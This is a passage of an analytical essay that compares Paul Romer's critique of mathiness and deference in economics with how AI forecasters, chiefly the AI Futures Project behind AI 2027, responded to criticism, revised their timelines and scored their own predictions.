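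Canducci bases much of the charge on titotal's findings, especially the unexplained 10 per cent, and that part is sound. The rest fits less well, because Canducci complains that equations made the forecast look more rigorous than it was, whereas titotal complained that it had hardly any equations. A few more would have shown readers what the code did.

The article also repeats a calculation by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. If AI 2027 needs eight conditions to hold and each has a 5 per cent chance, the probability of the whole scenario is 0.05⁸, or about 0.0000000039 per cent. The multiplication is correct only if the conditions are independent. If they tend to occur together, because rapid AI progress would bring about most of them, the probability could be as high as 5 per cent, more than a billion times greater. The 5 per cent is also a guess, and giving each condition a 50 per cent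 chance raises the result to about 0.4 per cent. A reader who took Marcus's result as a measured probability would be misled by the same unjustified precision that the article condemns.

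## Who checks the mathematics, in economics and in AI forecasting

A physicist outside the field, titotal, found the bug in AI 2027's timelines code by reading the code in their spare time. Romer doubted that economists still checked one another's work in this way. In 2015 he blamed the incentives of readers and authors, and in 2016 deference to admired leaders.

### The market for lemons

A market for lemons is one in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. The name comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, where a lemon is a bad car. Suppose half of used cars are worth $10,000, the rest are lemons worth $4,000, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers will pay no more than the average, $7,000, so people with good cars keep them. Soon only lemons are for sale, and the price falls to $4,000.

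Romer applied the idea to mathematical theory. As a made-up example, suppose checking a paper takes 10 hours, a sound paper is worth 15 hours of a reader's time, and mathiness is worth nothing. If 90 per cent of papers are sound, checking one brings an average benefit of 13.5 hours and is worth doing. If only 60 per cent are sound, the benefit falls to 9 hours and readers stop checking. Careful authors then get no credit, so they become less careful too. In the end only mathiness remains, which Romer thought might survive as entertainment. He compared presenting a model to doing a card trick, where the audience expects sleight of hand and it may become bad manners to reveal how the trick works.

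Romer suspected that growth theory had already reached this point. Nobody had caught the error in Lucas's proof. Lucas and Moll had kept their disputed analysis after Romer and others warned them about it, and a leading journal published it. Romer had expected publication to embarrass Lucas and Moll, so when they went ahead, he inferred that they and the editors might believe readers had come to accept mathiness.

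A few papers are weak evidence about the state of a discipline. Lucas and Moll may have thought Romer was wrong about the limits, and referees miss errors in every field. Not all readers have started to discount equations. The colleague who told Zachary Lipton to add more equations to a machine learning paper expected them to impress reviewers. Rewarding authors for adding mathematics that nobody checks may be a worse problem than the one Romer described.

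Papers also differ from used cars in that one reader can check a paper for everybody by publishing the result. A buyer who pays a mechanic to inspect a car learns about only that car, and the next buyer has to pay again. In Romer's terms, the check on a paper is nonrival, so one competent critic may be enough, as long as somebody has a reason to do the work.

### "Everybody does it"

Romer's article drew a defence of Lucas and Moll that he had not expected. Their sympathisers told him that economists follow an adversarial method, but none of them explained what that meant. Romer took it to mean that each side makes the best case it can and may withhold whatever would weaken its argument, as long as it says nothing false. Under these rules, Lucas and Moll could call their model "bounded" and leave readers to work out from the algebra how briefly the limit lasted.

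Romer analysed the disagreement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Economists as a group do best when they all disclose the weaknesses of their models, but any one of them does better still by hiding weaknesses while the others disclose theirs. Disclosure can survive if those who hide weaknesses lose their reputations, and Romer saw his article as a punishment of this kind. His opponents believed that disclosure had broken down long ago and that he was punishing one group for what everybody did. The two sides agreed about what Lucas and Moll had done but disagreed about how other economists behave, which is a question of fact.

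Neither side had good data on how widespread the problem was. Romer thought "freshwater" economists, the school associated with Chicago and Minnesota, had cut themselves off from the profession and were generalising from the people they talked to. The economist Scott Sumner, writing for Econlib in 2015, thought misleading research was much more widespread. He believed researchers often adjust a study until its t-statistic reaches 2, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and rarely mention that the first attempt gave 1.2. He admitted he couldn't prove it. If he is right, Romer was unfair to single out one school, but the practice still misleads readers.

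The comparison with a court is also imperfect, because a journal article has no opposing advocate with every reason to bring up what it leaves out. If the referees miss an omission, most readers will never hear the other side.

### Deference to leaders

In 2016, Romer described how a field could go wrong even if its members worked hard and meant well. According to him, it starts when a few researchers earn admiration for real advances in mathematical modelling. Admiration turns into deference, and others pursue the lines of work that these leaders recommend. In a healthy science, researchers who have never met can coordinate their work by looking at the same evidence and reaching the same view. Once they rely on leaders for coordination instead, they can keep agreeing with each other without the facts, and they set aside any facts that conflict with the leaders' theory.

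Romer took the pattern from the physicist Lee Smolin's description of string theorists in *The Trouble with Physics*. Smolin found them extremely self-confident and unusually united. They identified with their group as people do with a religion or a political party, and they took little interest in outside experts' work. They also read the evidence optimistically and failed to appreciate how much risk research ought to involve. They excused their neglect of data by saying that nobody could run experiments at the energies their theory describes. Smolin replied that they could have worked on many other unexplained facts in physics.

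Romer also drew on the philosopher Mario Bunge's distinction between research fields, where people coordinate by pursuing the truth, and belief fields, where they coordinate by following authorities. Belief fields aren't necessarily bad. The movement to abolish slavery, for example, needed somebody to decide whether imprisoning criminals counted as slavery, because no fact could settle the question. Bunge called a belief field that claims to be a science a pseudoscience.

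Romer's main example of deference was Lucas's 2003 presidential lecture to the American Economic Association. Lucas endorsed Prescott's estimate that technology shocks caused 84 per cent of the variation in output. The economist John Cochrane had found that the estimate had a t-statistic of about 1.2. Its standard error was therefore about 70 percentage points, and the usual margin of error covered everything from 0 to 100 per cent. Other methods produced estimates as low as zero. Romer thought Lucas had written more carefully about money both before and after the lecture, and could explain the difference only as loyalty to a friend.

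That is a guess about motive, and Lucas may simply have believed the estimate. Romer's stronger evidence is that some economists agreed with him in private but would not say so in public, and that some discouraged him from speaking. After he criticised Lucas, an angry friend of Lucas's told him, "you are killing Bob." Romer thought he could speak out because he had left academic life and no longer needed its journals or honours.

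Kocherlakota, who accepted much of the criticism of method, rejected this part. In *Thoughts on "The Trouble with Macroeconomics"* he called it "extremely misleading" to blame admiration for Lucas, Prescott and Thomas Sargent. He argued that several lines of research had flourished without their support, and sometimes against their opposition, while all three had pushed ideas that the mainstream never adopted. He instead blamed economists for prizing models that work like machines, giving precise answers to many questions, and the people who can make those machines more powerful. Gathering evidence about how people form expectations is messier and earns less credit. His explanation seems better than Romer's because it accounts for the same neglect of evidence without assuming that anyone was loyal or afraid.

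Andolfatto was more relaxed about the dispute and saw the rivalry between growth theories as a healthy competition of ideas. This view answers Romer's complaint about the lack of consensus, as long as each side reads the other's mathematics.

### Shunning

Romer proposed a harsher response than the problem he described required. In a passage that Sumner quotes, Romer says scientists should exclude anyone who has published even one paper that breaks the norms of science, along with anyone who promotes such papers. He proposed starting with narrow questions, such as whether an argument is correct and whether the words describe the result accurately.

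Sumner liked the questions but objected to shunning people as a punishment, replying, "Shun the paper, not the person." He expected Nobel laureates to survive being shunned but thought less eminent dissenters like himself were at risk. One of his readers went further, saying that anybody who talks of shunning has already given up honest debate for politics.

Romer soon gave his critics an example when he accused the economist Nick Rowe of laying down a "smoke screen" for price-taking theorists, although Rowe had been working with monopolistic competition for about thirty years. In *Further thoughts on Paul Romer* (2015), Sumner thought Romer was calling Rowe a believer in price-taking, and he became more sceptical of the whole campaign. A commenter pointed out that Romer had accused Rowe only of giving the believers cover. Either way, Romer was judging motives and may have judged them wrongly.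 People can answer his narrow questions about a paper without deciding whether its author is worth listening to.

### How forecasters treated a critic

The AI Futures Project did well in the most direct comparison with Lucas and Moll, which is how it responded to criticism. When titotal published the critique in June 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, agreed to correct several mistakes, and awarded $500 under their standing bounty for corrections. Lifland first said the critique would not significantly move their overall median, then amended his reply to say that it might, and it did. The code was public, so others could confirm what titotal had found. METR later published a simpler rival model, whose author openly disagreed with one of the project's most influential parameters.

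In the same exchange, a reader complained that the original write-up should have warned people how much it relied on judgement. Lifland agreed that some readers could come away with the wrong impression, but he hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer because he worried it would lead "non-rationalists" to dismiss a forecast he considered informative. (Rationalists are an online community interested in better reasoning that includes many AI forecasters.) Holding back a true statement because it would weaken the case is the adversarial method, and here it would have affected the readers least able to check the model.

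But Lifland explained all this publicly and added that his reluctance might be motivated reasoning. When the project released its next model in December, the modellers warned near the top of the announcement that nobody should trust it completely and that only some of its parameter values were based on data.

### Why the forecasts moved

In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which records their forecasts going back to 2018. It gives median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Lifland's entries include his reasons.

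| When | Lifland's median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Close to another forecaster's estimate |
| July 2022 | 2050 | AI did better than he expected on two tests, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He forgets, but probably faster progress than expected |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the AI 2027 model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
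| April 2025 | 2031 | Results from the finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and METR's finding that AI slowed developers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the next model |

Measurements of AI contributed to three of the seven changes, and probably to a fourth. The rest came from models or from other people. The table's mid-2024 entry comes closest to the deference Romer describes, and few economists have published anything as frank.

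Kokotajlo's median forecast fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, then rose to December 2030 by January 2026. The 2070 figure is a rough inference from the 30 per cent chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. A forecaster protecting a favourite date would be unlikely to move it in both directions, so the revisions are evidence of an open mind, though not of accuracy.

The largest recent change owed little to new data. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project said that its new model predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. It broke down a five-year version of the difference, using Lifland's parameters:

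- About two years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated.
- About one year came from new parameter estimates, including 0.6 years because time horizons had grown more slowly than expected.
- About one year came from projecting slower growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from counting the computing power that experiments need.

So measured time horizons directly accounted for only about an eighth of the shift. Most of it came from changes to the model, including the correction of an assumption about diminishing returns that the modellers had not realised they were making. Fixing a mistake is a good reason to change a forecast, but the data never constrained the date very tightly if one unnoticed assumption could help move it by two years.

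The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Part of the reason was a judgement by Kokotajlo. A new AI system had impressed him, so he lowered his guess at the time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

The forecast dates moved slightly earlier again in August, and that update included a case of deference whose effect can be estimated. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, adjusted for one AI system that was ahead of the trend, implied that coding uplift minus 1 was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months because, as Lifland and colleagues explain, he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. In his simple model,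 that choice delays the Automated Coder by about six months. This differs from the deference Romer describes, in which junior people silently follow leaders, because Kokotajlo heads the project, named the colleagues he deferred to and published the number.

Lifland also raised two of his parameters for research taste after seeing early results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Readers could not yet examine this new evidence. They also cannot fully check the November 2026 forecast, the earliest so far. It relies on measurement more than any other recent revision, because the modellers used METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence behind that estimate.

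### Scoring AI 2027

Forecasters can also check a model by waiting to see whether its predictions come true. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for AI 2027 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

Some predictions were much more accurate than others. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Among the tests, the biggest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, in which AI fixes real software faults. The story had the top score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5.

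The 65 per cent figure depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave between 58 and 66 per cent, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power. They were grading their own forecast, so it is reassuring that they chose the less favourable method.

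In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent of the predicted pace. They had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. At 75 per cent, the story's automation of coding would come 28 months after publication instead of 21, in mid-2027. The group described the story's section on mid-2026 as more of a miss, because China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort.

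Outsiders have also checked AI 2027's predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the SWE-bench prediction remarkably close, since an AI system had scored 82 per cent by the end of September 2025. This was too generous, because AI 2027 came out in April and its prediction was for the summer. For a forecast of only a few months, a result that was late and still three points short is a noticeable miss. The review also gave Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 80 per cent, while Lifland and Kokotajlo used 74.5 for the same system, so people can disagree about what to count even when the measure is a test score.

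Forecasters have applied similar checks to *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

Scores like these test the early part of a forecast more than the part people care about most. A forecaster could predict revenue in 2025 perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when AI takes over research. Some of AI 2027's successes were also easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge this about a passage that described things already true when they published it.

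### A small circle and a large audience

The people who check AI forecasts often work with the people who make them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* was a joint project with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, which ran the survey it analyses. Greenblatt, one of the two people Kokotajlo deferred to, co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. Under the AI Futures Project's April update, one commenter described his own forecast as falling between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After thinking about it more carefully, he moved to slightly later dates and said his views weren't very stable.

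People in this circle do disagree in public, which Romer found rare among macroeconomists. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* challenged Anthropic's forecast and predicted that it would be clearly falsified by the middle of 2027. The post may itself have been too cautious. It predicted that AI in early 2027 would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day, but METR's estimate for a leading system had already reached about a working week by November 2026.

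Formal peer review has played little part. The AI 2027 team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the story, although some saw only parts of it, and the bug in the code remained. Journal referees might not have caught it either, given what Lucas's referees missed. The public code and the bounty probably did more good than a couple of anonymous referees would have.

Most of the audience, however, will never open the code. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped to write and publicise the story, described the team as among the "smartest and most epistemically virtuous people I know". The AI Futures Project says that Kokotajlo testified to a United States Senate subcommittee in September 2026. In January, several newspapers reported that he had delayed his forecast, and some exaggerated the change by comparing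 the old most likely year with a new median. Lifland and colleagues corrected them, but conceded that they had not published their old medians very prominently.

One reader who followed the argument over titotal's critique said he had never given the technical analysis much weight. He had changed his mind about AI only because forecasters with a good record found an early date plausible. Romer's lemons argument predicts that readers will discount the mathematics in this way. Trusting the forecasters instead can be sensible when they have a record to judge, but it gives them little reason to get the mathematics right.
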